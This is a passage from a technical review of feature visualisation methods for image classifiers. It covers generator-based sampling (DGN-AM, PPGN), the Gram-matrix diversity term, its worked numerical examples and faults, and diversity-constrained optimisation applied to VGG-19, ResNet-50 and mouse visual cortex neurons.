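Other classes gave patches of texture instead of a recognisable object, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator was the cause. They took five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", and moved the typical views (a whole bus, a cat standing) into new classes. These views made up only 2% of the school buses and 3% of the tabby cats, compared with 31% of the table lamps, which DGN-AM draws well. In a network retrained with the new classes, the logits for typical views produced whole buses and standing cats, while the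 logits for the remaining images still produced fragments. The fragments therefore seem to come from the mixture of views within a class, and the generator can draw the whole object if the unit responds to a narrower set.

DGN-AM can produce some variety by activating a second unit together with the first. Pairing "American lobster" with "candles" produced an image of people eating lobster from a plate, and pairing "prison" with "candles" produced a prison at night. When the algorithm only added the two activations, the unit that was easier to activate often dominated the image, so the algorithm also subtracted a penalty for the difference between the activations. This method finds new facets, but the researcher has to guess which second unit will reveal one.

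### From climbing to sampling

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, attributed the lack of variety to the search method. Gradient ascent stops at one peak, even when other peaks are nearly as high. A sampler ideally visits each kind of image in proportion to its probability. If 60% of the images that fit a class show one facet and 40% show another, a good sampler draws the two facets in that ratio.

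The probability of an image x given class c is proportional to p(x)·p(c|x), where p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images and p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the class. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with a separate gradient for each part, and random noise turns the climb into a sampler:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

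The first added term moves the image towards a more natural image of any kind. The second moves it towards an image that the classifier assigns to the class more confidently. The third is random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which makes the search jump around. Here ε₁ scales the prior term and ε₂ the class term, the reverse of the first section's update rule.

Nobody can write down p(x) for natural images, but the rule needs only its gradient. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added noise, supplies an estimate. If R(x) is its cleaned-up version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise it learned to remove, then

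∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

For example, suppose each clean value is a single number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best denoiser turns 2 into about 1.98, so the estimated slope of log p at 2 is −0.02/0.01, or about −2, which matches the true slope.

The rule also describes the earlier methods. Plain activation maximisation (for log probability) has no prior and no noise. Adding a penalty on squared pixel values amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around grey, and there is still no noise. DGN-AM has the same simple prior on its codes. When the prior has one peak and there is no noise, separate runs tend to end at the same kind of image.

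Nguyen and colleagues compared several versions of their method, which they abbreviated PPGN. They judged each by whether a long run moved from one kind of image to another:

| Method | Searches over | ε₁ (prior) | ε₂ (class) | ε₃ (noise) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | 1 | 100,000 | 25.6 | Blurry images that barely change over hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM, as rerun for comparison | Codes | 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | Realistic images of one kind |
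| PPGN-h | Codes | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Codes | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | The best images, with much more variety |

PPGN-h used a separate autoencoder for the codes, which apparently learned a poor model of them. The Joint versions instead drew an image from the code and used the classifier's layers to convert it back to a code. The difference between the new code and the old one served as the gradient of the prior. One Joint version also added noise to the image and to two layers of features. It moved between kinds of image slightly faster but drew them slightly worse.

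The authors' 2019 survey attributes the gain in variety to both the learned prior and the added noise. In the best version, the noise cannot have contributed much, because its level was 10⁻¹⁷ and the codes have an average activation of about 10. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away a change that small even when it is added to 1. More noise during sampling often made the images worse without reliably making the search move faster. The rerun of DGN-AM used the same noise level, so its difference from the best version comes from the learned prior. Varying ε₁ for "planetarium" supports this. With no prior, the run stayed at one image. With a small ε₁ it moved between different planetariums, and with a large ε₁ it drifted into generic images that no longer showed planetariums.

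The best version's "pool table" images showed green, blue and red felt in various rooms, with varied lighting and camera angles, and its volcanoes ranged from dormant to erupting. Nguyen and colleagues collected these images from ten runs of 200 steps per class, discarding any to which the classifier gave a probability below 0.97. They also measured similarity between images of the same class with MS-SSIM, which compares local structure. Lower scores mean more variety, and PPGN images averaged 0.23 while real ImageNet photographs averaged 0.10. The comparison does not include DGN-AM, so the evidence that PPGN improved on it comes from judging images by eye.

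PPGN also works on hidden units. For a fifth-layer unit that earlier research had identified as a face detector, it produced human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. The houses are the most informative, because nobody looking for a face detector would have thought to test them.

### What the photographs contributed

Each of these methods gives up part of optimisation's main advantage over dataset examples, which is that irrelevant objects should not appear. Wei and colleagues took their styles from photographs, and their patch prior pulled colours and textures towards photographs of the class they were visualising. Multifaceted feature visualisation takes its facets and starting images from photographs. For "milk can", a related method of Nguyen and colleagues produced a can with no relevant setting when it started without an average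 photograph, and a can on a table when it started from an average with a blurry brown surface. They cite such details as evidence that the network has learned the context of objects. But the brown surface was there before the first step, so the image shows only that the logit is compatible with a table, not that a table raises it.

A generator makes this harder to notice, because it can add context at any stage. DGN-AM drew grass around a lawn mower, and Nguyen and colleagues argued that the grass makes it more likely that the unit responds to grass. But the generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, in which mowers presumably often stand on grass, so it may draw grass around a mower even if the unit responds only to the mower.

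They tested how far the generator determines the result by training three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of normal images and 1,000 of altered versions. The altered images were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, images generated for the altered classes' logits showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, so the generator does not force every image to look natural. This is good evidence about colour, sharpness and layout, but they did not test whether a set of images has the right facets. They also used DGN-AM, which lacked the learned prior over codes that later gave PPGN its variety.

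A prior can hide facets as well as add detail. DGN-AM drew human and animal faces badly, even for units that respond to them. When Nguyen and colleagues used PPGN with a captioning network, PPGN often failed to draw people and giraffes, which were not among the categories the generator was trained on. A missing facet may therefore mean either that the unit does not respond to it or that the generator cannot draw it.

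Photographs edited by hand can settle some of these doubts. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes how images optimised for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches without birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the captioning network still reported a bird. This test confirmed the error that the optimised images had suggested, without using the generator.

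## The diversity term of 2017, its results and its faults

The earlier methods got their variety from photographs, switched-off units or a generator. The diversity term only requires the images in a batch to differ from one another, so it needs none of these. *Feature Visualization* credits Alexander Mordvintsev with introducing the term and Chris Olah with refining it. They and Ludwig Schubert thought that sampling from a generator worked very well but could be tricky, and they presented the diversity term as a simple alternative.

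The article uses GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1. Its nine main blocks are named mixed3a to mixed5b, so mixed4a is the third and mixed5a the eighth.

### Style transfer in reverse

The measure of similarity comes from style transfer, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2015 for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. The algorithm optimises an image until its activations match the photograph's, which preserves the content, and its Gram matrices match the painting's, which reproduces the colours and brushwork. A Gram matrix can describe style because it records which channels are active together but not where in the image they are active. The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of two images and penalises similarity between them.

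Let F_i(x, y) be the activation of channel i at position (x, y) in a chosen layer. The Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels:

G_ij = Σ over x, y of F_i(x, y) · F_j(x, y)

A diagonal entry such as G_11 is the sum of one channel's squared activations, so it measures how active that channel is across the whole image. An off-diagonal entry is large when two channels are strongly active at the same positions. A layer with 500 channels gives a matrix of 250,000 numbers, whatever the size of the image.

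The algorithm computes a matrix G_a for each image a in the batch and writes its entries out as one long list, vec(G_a). The diversity term is then

C_diversity = −Σ over a, Σ over b ≠ a of cos(vec(G_a), vec(G_b))

Olah and colleagues maximise this together with the usual activation. If we add up the activations of the images and write w for the diversity weight, the whole objective is

Σ over a of activation(x_a) + w · C_diversity

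The double sum counts every pair twice, once as (a, b) and once as (b, a). The penalty for two images is therefore twice their similarity, and a batch of four has twelve terms. Backpropagation gives each pixel a derivative with two parts, one that raises the unit's activation and one that makes the image less like the rest of the batch. Because the second part depends on the current state of the other images, the algorithm has to optimise them all together.

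Multiplying out the dot product explains how the comparison works. Write f_a(p) for the list of all channel activations at position p in image a. Then

vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) = Σ over p, Σ over q of (f_a(p) · f_b(q))²

The formula compares every position in one image with every position in the other, so the location of a pattern does not affect the similarity. Since squares cannot be negative, the similarity is always between 0 and 1. Once negative activations are set to zero, it is 0 only if no channel is active in both images.

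### Two channels and two positions

A layer with two channels and two positions is enough to show the effect. Channel 1 detects fur, channel 2 detects eyes, and the positions are left and right. Image A has fur on the left and an eye on the right. Image B has them swapped. Image C has both on the left.

| Image | Channel 1 (left, right) | Channel 2 (left, right) | Gram matrix as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
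| A | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 1 |
| C | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, 2, 2, 1 |

A and B have the same Gram matrix, so their similarity is 1. For A and C, the dot product is 16 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 17, and the lengths of the lists are √17 and 5. The similarity is therefore 17/(5√17), or 0.82. It is below 1 because fur and eye coincide in C but not in A.

Raw activations give a different ranking. Written out in full, A is (2, 0, 0, 1), B is (0, 2, 1, 0) and C is (2, 0, 1, 0). The cosine similarity is 0 for A and B but 0.8 for A and C. By this measure, moving a pattern sideways makes a completely different image.

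If the diversity term compared raw activations, an optimiser could satisfy it by drawing the same thing in different places, while barely lowering the activation. The channel objective in Lucent's *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for a widely used code library, averages a channel's activation over all positions, and the resulting images tend to repeat one feature. Shifting that pattern slightly barely changes the average. The Gram matrix removes the reward for shifting it, apart from small effects at the edges of the image and in layers that skip positions.

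The diversity term also does not reward some differences that a researcher might want to see, such as a difference in the number of objects alone, or a new arrangement of the same parts at the layer where it compares the images. If one image contains a single ball on a blank background and another contains two identical balls, every entry of the second Gram matrix is twice as large. Cosine similarity ignores this scaling, so the two images count as identical. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2016 that the number of objects was one of the things that distinguished facets in later layers.

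### From formula to code

Olah and colleagues released their code as a library called Lucid, and one of its notebooks reproduces the article's result for channel 9 of mixed5a. It starts with four images, each 128 pixels square, and maximises

(channel 9 at mixed5a_pre_relu) − 100 × (diversity at mixed5a)

The suffix "pre_relu" refers to activations before the network sets negative values to zero. After that step, a unit with a negative value outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so an optimisation that started with the unit inactive could not progress. Using the earlier activations avoids this problem.

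After 512 steps, a fifth of the number in the article, the notebook prints 745.2, presumably the final value of the whole objective. If so, the activation part must be at least 745, since the penalty cannot be negative. Under the published formula, the penalty for four identical images would be 12 × 100 = 1,200. A weight of 100 is therefore reasonable for this network, but it would be far too large for a unit whose activation peaked at 10.

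The same weight also has different effects in different versions of the code. The published formula adds up the similarities without dividing by the number of images. Code for the same calculation in *How to penalize cosine similarity using torch.nn.CosineSimilarity?*, a question on the forum of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, divides the result by the batch size. This division reduces the largest penalty for four images at weight 100 from 1,200 to 300. The Lucid notebook calls Lucid's diversity function without displaying its calculation, so it doesn't show which figure applies there.

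The division changes the balance between the activation and diversity terms only if the code does not also average the activations over the batch. Even if it does, the best weight depends on the number of images. Each image has one other image to differ from in a batch of two, and three in a batch of four. At the same weight and similarity, the pressure on each image to differ is therefore three times as strong in the larger batch, so a researcher who enlarges the batch should lower the weight.

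The code in the forum question puts a minus sign in front of the similarities and calls the result "loss". Training code normally minimises a loss, and minimising this one would make the images more alike. The term penalises similarity only if the program maximises it or subtracts it from another loss, as the notebook's formula does. The question also includes two loops that calculate each similarity but never add it to the total. Both always return zero, so they would not make the images more varied, and they would give no error message.

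Lucent, an adaptation of Lucid for PyTorch, documents the same diversity term. It describes the Gram matrix as a correlation matrix, which is slightly loose because a true correlation would first subtract each channel's average. Lucent also has an objective with the opposite purpose, called alignment, which keeps corresponding objects in the same place across a series of images that gradually changes from one unit to another. Because position matters here, alignment measures the direct distance between neighbouring images at a layer, without a Gram matrix.

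Neither library is easy to run today. Lucid's maintainers describe it as research code and do not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the software it depends on. A programmer who modified a copy of Lucent reports that the original seems abandoned and no longer works with the default libraries in Colab, Google's online notebook service.

### Which differences count

Both libraries let the researcher choose the layer at which to compare the images. Early layers respond to colours, edges and simple textures, so a comparison there rewards differences in these features, even between images of the same object. Later layers respond to larger parts and whole objects. At the last hidden layer, neural collapse may leave few differences to reward.

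The notebook compares the images at the same layer as the unit. Every successful image strongly activates channel 9, so the Gram matrices all have a large entry for that channel, and their similarity cannot fall to 0. The images can still differ in the layer's other channels. The term treats all of these channels alike, although some probably detect features of channel 9's usual input, such as the pattern on a ball, and others may have nothing to do with it.

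*Feature Visualization* does not compare layers or measure the effect of the weight. Olah and colleagues say that a diversity term can take many forms and that they have little understanding of the benefits of each. Their main text mentions penalising the cosine similarity of the examples and using style transfer to display a feature in different styles. The Gram-matrix formula, which combines the two, appears only in a footnote.

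That may explain an error in the 2019 survey. Nguyen and colleagues describe the 2017 method as increasing the distance between the optimised image and a reference image, measured for example by cosine similarity in pixel space. In the footnote, the method uses no reference image and compares layer activations for every pair of images in the batch.

Comparing pixels is even more sensitive to position than comparing raw activations. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between lighter and darker than grey can be written as (1, −1, 1, −1). Moving the stripes by one pixel gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two rows is −1, the lowest possible value, although a person would see the same stripes in both.

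The survey also raises the question of how far apart the images should be and by which measure, which applies to any diversity term. An experiment in *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers* (Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. It uses a simple model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The model has one filter, which compares the centre of a small region with its surroundings, and one stage that adjusts for the strength of the signal. It responds only to mid-range frequencies and ignores overall brightness.

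Broderick and colleagues generated pairs of metamers that all produced the same response from the model as a photograph of Albert Einstein. Each image began as different white noise. Without a penalty, the two images in a pair looked the same to a person, and a researcher might have concluded that all of this model's metamers look alike. The team then added penalties that pushed the two images apart in three different ways:

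- A measure that approximates human judgements of image quality produced one image with a darker face and one with a brighter face.
- A penalty on similarity in the low frequencies added a broad, high-contrast diagonal grating to one of the images.
- A penalty on similarity in vertical structure produced one image with more vertical detail and one with more horizontal detail.

The mean squared error between the two images' pixels was about the same for the pair without a penalty as for the other pairs. People cannot tell one sample of fine white noise from another, so a pixel-based diversity term could be satisfied by two images that look identical.

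This model is a useful test because its invariances were known in advance, although it is far simpler than an image classifier and the team matched a whole response instead of maximising a single unit. Each of the three penalties revealed a real difference that the model ignores, and no two revealed the same one. A set of varied images therefore depends on what the researcher chose to measure as well as on what the network responds to.

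The weight on the diversity term sets how much activation the optimiser will give up for a given reduction in similarity. It controls the distance between images only indirectly, and the resulting distance varies from unit to unit. Cadena and colleagues made distance the goal, by searching for images that are as distinct as possible while still strongly activating the unit.

### Curves, fur and balls

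*Feature Visualization* illustrates the term with a handful of units and compares the results with a single optimised image and with photographs that activate the same unit. For unit 97 of mixed4a, the term produced four different images of curved patterns, which Olah and colleagues call facets. The images do not show whether the unit responds to four separate kinds of curve or equally well to a continuous range of curves, because a diversity term would spread the images out in either case.

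Unit 143 of the same layer is a clearer example, because the extra images changed the interpretation. The single optimised image contained two eyes and edges that curved only downwards, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur.

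They then checked this idea against photographs from the dataset and found it broadly correct. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. The spoon has neither a head nor eyes, so it is good evidence against the dog-head interpretation, but it doesn't show how much of the response comes from texture and how much from colour.

The images without eyes are stronger evidence than those with eyes, because they suggest that the unit can activate strongly without eyes. This holds only if the images without eyes do strongly activate the unit, and the article does not give the activation for each image.

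In mixed5a, a later layer, the diverse images differed in the kind of object they showed. Unit 9 responds to balls, and its diverse images showed several types of ball, as did the photographs. The images for unit 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars, which raises the separate question of whether the unit represents a single concept.

These examples show that the term can reveal things that a single optimised image leaves out, but not how often it does so. The article gives no count of units that gained new facets, and its authors judged the agreement with the photographs by eye. The comparison with photographs is still important to the method, because a diversity term will produce differences whether or not they are relevant to the unit.

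### Stray eyes

The first fault Olah and colleagues name in their approach is that the pressure to be different can introduce unrelated content, such as eyes. They do not explain why the content is so often eyes. One plausible reason is that many ImageNet classes are animals, so a network trained on them has many channels that respond to faces. Adding an eye would then change many entries of the Gram matrix at once.

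An example with invented numbers shows how a pair of images with such content can score highest. Suppose the optimiser compares three pairs. In the first, both images show the pattern that activates the unit most. The second is the same, except that one image also has stray eyes, which slightly lower its activation. In the third, each image shows a different facet that the unit responds to, one a little more weakly than the other. A pair's score is the sum of its two activations minus 2 × w × similarity.

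| Pair of images | Activations | Similarity | Score | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 and 10 | 1 | 20 − 2w | 19.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| One with stray eyes | 10 and 9.5 | 0.6 | 19.5 − 1.2w | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Two true facets | 10 and 9 | 0.4 | 19 − 0.8w | 18.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |

Identical images score highest for weights below 0.625. Between 0.625 and 1.25, the pair with stray eyes scores highest, and above 1.25 the true facets do. If the code divided the similarities by the batch size but summed the activations, these thresholds would double to 1.25 and 2.5.

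A larger weight solves the problem here only because the true facets are less alike than the images with and without eyes. If the eyes also reduced the similarity to 0.4, the pair with and without eyes would score 19.5 − 0.8w, which is higher than the true facets at every weight. Comparing the images at another layer might help, if eyes changed the activations less there. If the eyes reduced the similarity only to 0.8, that pair would never score highest, and the optimiser would switch directly from identical images to the true facets as the weight increased.

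Very large weights cause another problem. Suppose a fourth pair has activations of 10 and 4 and a similarity of 0.1, because its second image shows hardly anything that the unit responds to. This pair scores 14 − 0.2w, which is higher than the true facets' score once the weight w exceeds about 8.3. Optimisation would then favour this pair, even though making the second image different removed most of its activation.

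Checking the activation of each image would expose the fourth pair but not the stray eyes. In the table, the image with eyes has an activation of 9.5, while the weaker of the true facets has 9. A better test is to erase the suspicious part and measure the activation again. Erasing the eyes should return the activation to about 10 if they are stray, but lower it if they are part of what the unit responds to.

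### Differences that are not natural ones

The diverse images can also differ in an unnatural way. Olah and colleagues give the example of unit 9, where a researcher might want one image of footballs and others of golf balls or tennis balls, but the diversity term did not separate the types that clearly.

Nothing in the objective refers to types of ball. It rewards lower similarity, and it stops separating the images when a further reduction would cost too much activation. The unit from the second section that adds two detectors, relu(u·x) + relu(v·x), shows where this can end. Take two images of length 1 that each combine u and v in non-negative amounts, and use the cosine similarity between the images themselves to keep the arithmetic simple. At a weight of 0.4, the scores are as follows:

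- Two equal blends have activations of 1.41 each and a similarity of 1, so they score 2.83 − 0.80 = 2.03.
- Two pure facets have activations of 1 each and a similarity of 0, so they score 2.00.
- The best pair is 0.96u + 0.29v together with 0.29u + 0.96v. The activations are 1.25 each and the similarity is 0.56, which gives 2.50 − 0.45 = 2.05.

Each image in the best pair is mostly one facet but still contains some of the other. If u stood for footballs and v for golf balls, the images would show two balls of mixed type. Below a weight of about 0.35, both images are equal blends. Above that, the blends gradually become less even, and from 0.5 upwards each image is a pure facet. A real unit may have many facets with different strengths, and a single weight may not separate them all.

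Olah and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on a dataset, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, can separate a unit's facets more naturally. A photograph of a football normally contains no golf ball, so groups of photographs already separate the two kinds of ball. But Olah and colleagues add that such methods may be less helpful for understanding how the network will behave on data unlike the photographs.

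## Spreading images apart while activation stays high, in VGG-19 and visual cortex

The same diversity weight can reduce one unit's activation far more than another's, so Cadena and colleagues set a limit on the loss of activation in advance, then spread the images as far apart as that limit allowed. They describe the 2017 diversity term as concurrent work with a similar idea but a different measure of likeness.

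They wanted a method that could discover unfamiliar invariances. In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues had measured how well units tolerate changes such as rotation, but their method can only test changes that a researcher has already thought of.

### A cell with a known invariance

Simple and complex cells provided a test with a known answer. Both respond to a Gabor patch, a small group of stripes that fades out towards its edges, but only the complex cell keeps responding when the phase changes. The standard "energy model" of a complex cell adds the squares of two filters' outputs, like the toy unit in the second section. The filters have the same orientation and stripe width, but their phases are 90 degrees apart. A patch with phase φ is a mixture of the same two patterns in proportions cos φ and sin φ, so the patches form a circle in the space of images. The cell responds equally to all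 of them, so a good diversity term should spread its images around the whole circle.

Cadena and colleagues ran the test on the less perfect complex cell from the first section. This cell slightly prefers one phase, so most runs without a diversity term converge towards it. With a diversity weight of 2, the six images were evenly spaced over all phases. Larger weights produced some images that no longer matched the cell's preferences.

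### The objective

The algorithm starts with a batch of white-noise images and maximises

L = Σ over i of a(x_i) + α · Σ over i of log P(x_i) + λ · min over i ≠ j of d(x_i, x_j)

The first term adds up the unit's activations. In the second, P(x_i) is the probability of image x_i under a natural-image prior, and α sets the prior's weight. The third term is the diversity weight λ times the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their activations in the convolutional layer just before the unit's own.

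The prior was PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies these predictions to get a probability for the whole image. Cadena and colleagues set α to 0.0005 after looking at some trial images. They also fixed the overall magnitude of each image and damped high frequencies in the gradient.

Unlike the Gram-matrix term, this distance depends on position, so an image and a shifted copy of it count as different. For a whole channel, that would reward trivial shifts. But Cadena and colleagues visualise one neuron at a time, in an image exactly the size of its receptive field, the area that affects the neuron. Shifting a pattern within that area normally lowers the neuron's activation, so a shift that leaves activation high is useful evidence that the neuron tolerates it.

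### How much activation to give up

For each unit, Cadena and colleagues tried eleven diversity weights, starting at 0.02 and doubling up to 20.48. They kept the largest weight for which the average activation of the images stayed above 90% of the maximum. For the model complex cell they used a threshold of 80%, because its activation stays above that level at every phase. They chose 90% for real networks by looking at how the images changed as the activation fell.

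This rule makes units easier to compare, because each loses at most a tenth of its activation, whatever weight it needs. But the limit applies to the average, so a single image can still activate the unit weakly. If five of six images have the full activation and the sixth has only 40% of it, the average is 90%.

A threshold also produces some variety in units that have no invariance. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels and the length of the image is fixed, its activation is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the image and the unit's filter. An image 26 degrees from the filter therefore still produces 90% of the maximum activation. At a threshold of 90%, two images on opposite sides of the filter can be 52 degrees apart, although the unit has only one preferred pattern. At 80%, they can be 74 degrees apart. The distance between images is therefore evidence of invariance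 only if it is larger than it would be for a unit with no invariance.

### Smallest distance or average distance

Cadena and colleagues consider it important to maximise the smallest distance between images rather than the average. They argue that for the energy model, the average Euclidean distance is largest when half of the images are at one phase and half are at the opposite phase, so the batch would contain only two different images. They add that more than four evenly spaced images would have a smaller average distance.

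We can check this with four images on a circle of radius 1. The sums below count each of the six pairs once. A diversity term is meant to raise the distances and lower the cosine similarities.

| Angles of the four images | Smallest distance | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Sum of cosine similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0°, 180°, 180° | 0 | 8 | 16 | −2 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 1.41 | 9.66 | 16 | −2 |
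| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 0 | 5.66 | 8 | 2 |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0.52 | 4.97 | 4.80 | 3.60 |

On the full circle, the two arrangements tie on squared distance and on cosine similarity, but the even spread has the larger sum of plain distances. This also holds for six images, where the sum is 22.39 for the even spread and 18 for the duplicates. The statement about average Euclidean distance is therefore too strong. Cadena and colleagues give the average for the duplicates as 90 degrees, which suggests that they measured along the circle instead of straight across it. The two arrangements also tie by that measure.

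Their advice is still sound, because an objective that scores both arrangements equally does not push the optimiser to cover the circle. The problem is worse when the vectors contain no negative numbers, as with activations that have passed through a threshold at zero and the Gram matrices built from them. The angle between two such vectors cannot exceed 90 degrees. In the last two rows of the table, which use only a quarter of the circle, all three sums favour duplicates at the two extremes. Optimising with a term that adds up cosine similarities, like the one from 2017, could therefore produce two pairs of identical images for a unit that responds equally well to everything in between.

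The smallest distance is zero whenever two images coincide, so it favours the even spread in both cases. However, the diversity term pushes apart only the closest pair at each step, so it does not directly separate the other images in the batch.

### What VGG-19 learned to ignore

Cadena and colleagues studied VGG-19's layers from conv1_2 to conv3_4. They expected invariance around conv3_1, the first layer of the third convolutional block, because they had previously found that this part of the network best predicted activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), which contains many complex cells.

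In conv3_1, which has 256 units, the smallest distance between any two images was 2 to 100 times larger with the diversity term than with separate random starts, while the average activation was at most 10% lower. Units in a network with the same design but random weights showed much less invariance at every layer tested, so most of the effect comes from training. This control also accounts for the variety that an activation threshold produces by itself, since the random units were allowed the same drop in activation.

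There are two reasons to be cautious about the figure of 100. In the conference version by Cadena and colleagues, the horizontal axis of the histogram for this layer ends at 25. The ratio also depends on the distance between the two most similar images from the random starts. If two runs end at nearly the same image, that distance is close to zero, and even a modest spread gives a very large ratio. The lower end of the range is more informative, because it shows that the distance at least doubled even for the least invariant units.

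### Textures and shapes

The images suggested that some units detect textures and others detect shapes. One unit in conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. Its response depended on the spacing of the grid and the colour of the lines, but not on the lines' position or orientation or the colour of the background. Another unit responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field. Its response stayed high when the pattern changed colour or size, but not when it moved.

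Cadena and colleagues quantified this impression in two ways. For the first, they optimised an image twice as large as the receptive field so that crops taken from anywhere in it would activate the unit, then divided the average activation of the crops by that of the six diverse images. This ratio is high for a texture detector, because any piece of its preferred texture activates it, and low for a shape detector, because most crops put the shape in the wrong place.

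For the second measurement, Cadena and colleagues mixed the six images in pairs, 15 in all, by averaging their pixels and restoring the original magnitude, then measured the unit's activation for each mixture. A texture detector's activation fell sharply, because averaging two differently placed grids spoils both. A shape detector usually stayed active. A toy corner detector shows how this could happen. It combines one complex cell for a horizontal edge with another for a vertical edge, so each edge can move a little without affecting the response. Mixing two corners that activate it gives another corner with slightly different edges.

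Units in VGG-19 that scored high on one measurement tended to score low on the other, although a unit could in principle score high on both, as a complex cell would. This tendency was especially strong in the third block, where tolerance of shifts also declined in later layers.

Visualising a whole channel can hide the pattern that a single neuron prefers, as happened with one of the shape detectors. The single neuron preferred a circular pattern in the top right corner, with rays pointing towards the bottom left. When Cadena and colleagues optimised the larger image for all crops together, they got a field of oriented edges without the circular pattern. They point out that maximising a whole channel, as Olah and colleagues usually did, has nearly the same effect.

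### A different result in ResNet-50

Cadena and colleagues repeated the experiment on early layers of ResNet-50, whose receptive fields are about the same size. At the same 90% threshold, the images were less diverse on average than those for VGG-19. Almost no unit behaved like a texture detector, but mixtures of two diverse images still produced high activations. ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 and classifies them about as accurately, so the difference probably comes from the networks' designs.

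The distances are only roughly comparable between networks, because each network's distance is computed from its own features. The two texture and shape measurements don't have this problem, because they are ratios of activations. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the lack of shift-tolerant units may explain why style transfer works better with VGG features than with residual network features.

They also applied the method to a three-layer network trained to predict how neurons in monkey V1 respond to photographs. It recovered simple and complex cells but no other kind of invariance, so they concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. They generated the images from the model and did not show them to the monkeys. Later studies found more variety.

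### Testing the images on living neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed the images to the mice whose neurons they were meant to activate. They call the images varied exciting inputs, though earlier versions of the paper called them diverse exciting inputs.

On the first day, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of V1 neurons with a microscope that detects calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. Overnight, they trained four copies of a convolutional network to predict the recorded responses and optimised images for the average of their predictions. On the second day, they showed the mouse those images and recorded the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses to new photographs was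 0.71, corrected for noise in the recordings.

For each neuron, they first found the image with the highest predicted response, known as the most exciting input. They then started from 20 noisy copies of it and minimised

L = (1/20) · Σ over i of max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ · min over i ≠ j of d(x_i, x_j)

Here r_i is the predicted response to image i and r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting input. An image at 80% of the best response adds 0.05 to the sum. Once an image reaches 85%, it adds nothing, and only the distance matters. The team kept the largest weight for which all 20 images stayed above 85%.

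Ding and colleagues measured distance in pixels and blurred the gradient at every step to suppress fine detail. They also repeated the optimisation with a distance based on the predicted responses of the whole population of neurons, and got similar images. Finally, they tested whether the mouse's visual cortex could distinguish the images. A simple classifier used the activity of the V1 population to identify which of two images the mouse had seen, with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

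The images strongly activated living neurons, though less than the model predicted. Ding and colleagues tested 500 neurons from eight mice with all 20 images. The average response was 75% of the response to the most exciting input, compared with the predicted 85%. In a second experiment, they showed ten images 20 times each to 149 neurons from two mice, and the average was 74%. Only 18.4% of those 1,490 images fell detectably below 85%, but the recordings are noisy, so others may also have fallen short. The team estimated the typical response to a single image at between 64% and 73%.

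They chose most of these neurons for their high diversity, though a check on randomly selected neurons gave the same overall picture.

The most important control used images at least as close to the most exciting input as the 20 optimised images were. If any small change had preserved the response, these images should have produced equally strong responses. Images with random changes produced only 55% of the response to the optimised images, and similar-looking pieces of photographs produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated only particular changes of that size.

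The search for photographs also shows why optimisation was useful. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million pieces of ImageNet photographs through the model. Only 0.006% reached the 85% threshold, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such pieces. The pieces that reached the threshold looked like the optimised images but were less varied.

### Receptive fields with two parts

To compare neurons, Ding and colleagues converted the average distance between a neuron's images into a diversity index:

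D = (d − d_simple) / (d_complex − d_simple)

Here d_simple and d_complex are the distances for ideal simple and complex cells, so an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Subtracting d_simple removes the variety that the 85% threshold allows even without invariance. The 10,228 neurons measured this way formed a continuous range between the two extremes.

Some neurons behaved like the texture detectors in VGG-19. Many others needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, as a shape detector does, but responded to any piece of a certain texture in the other part. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

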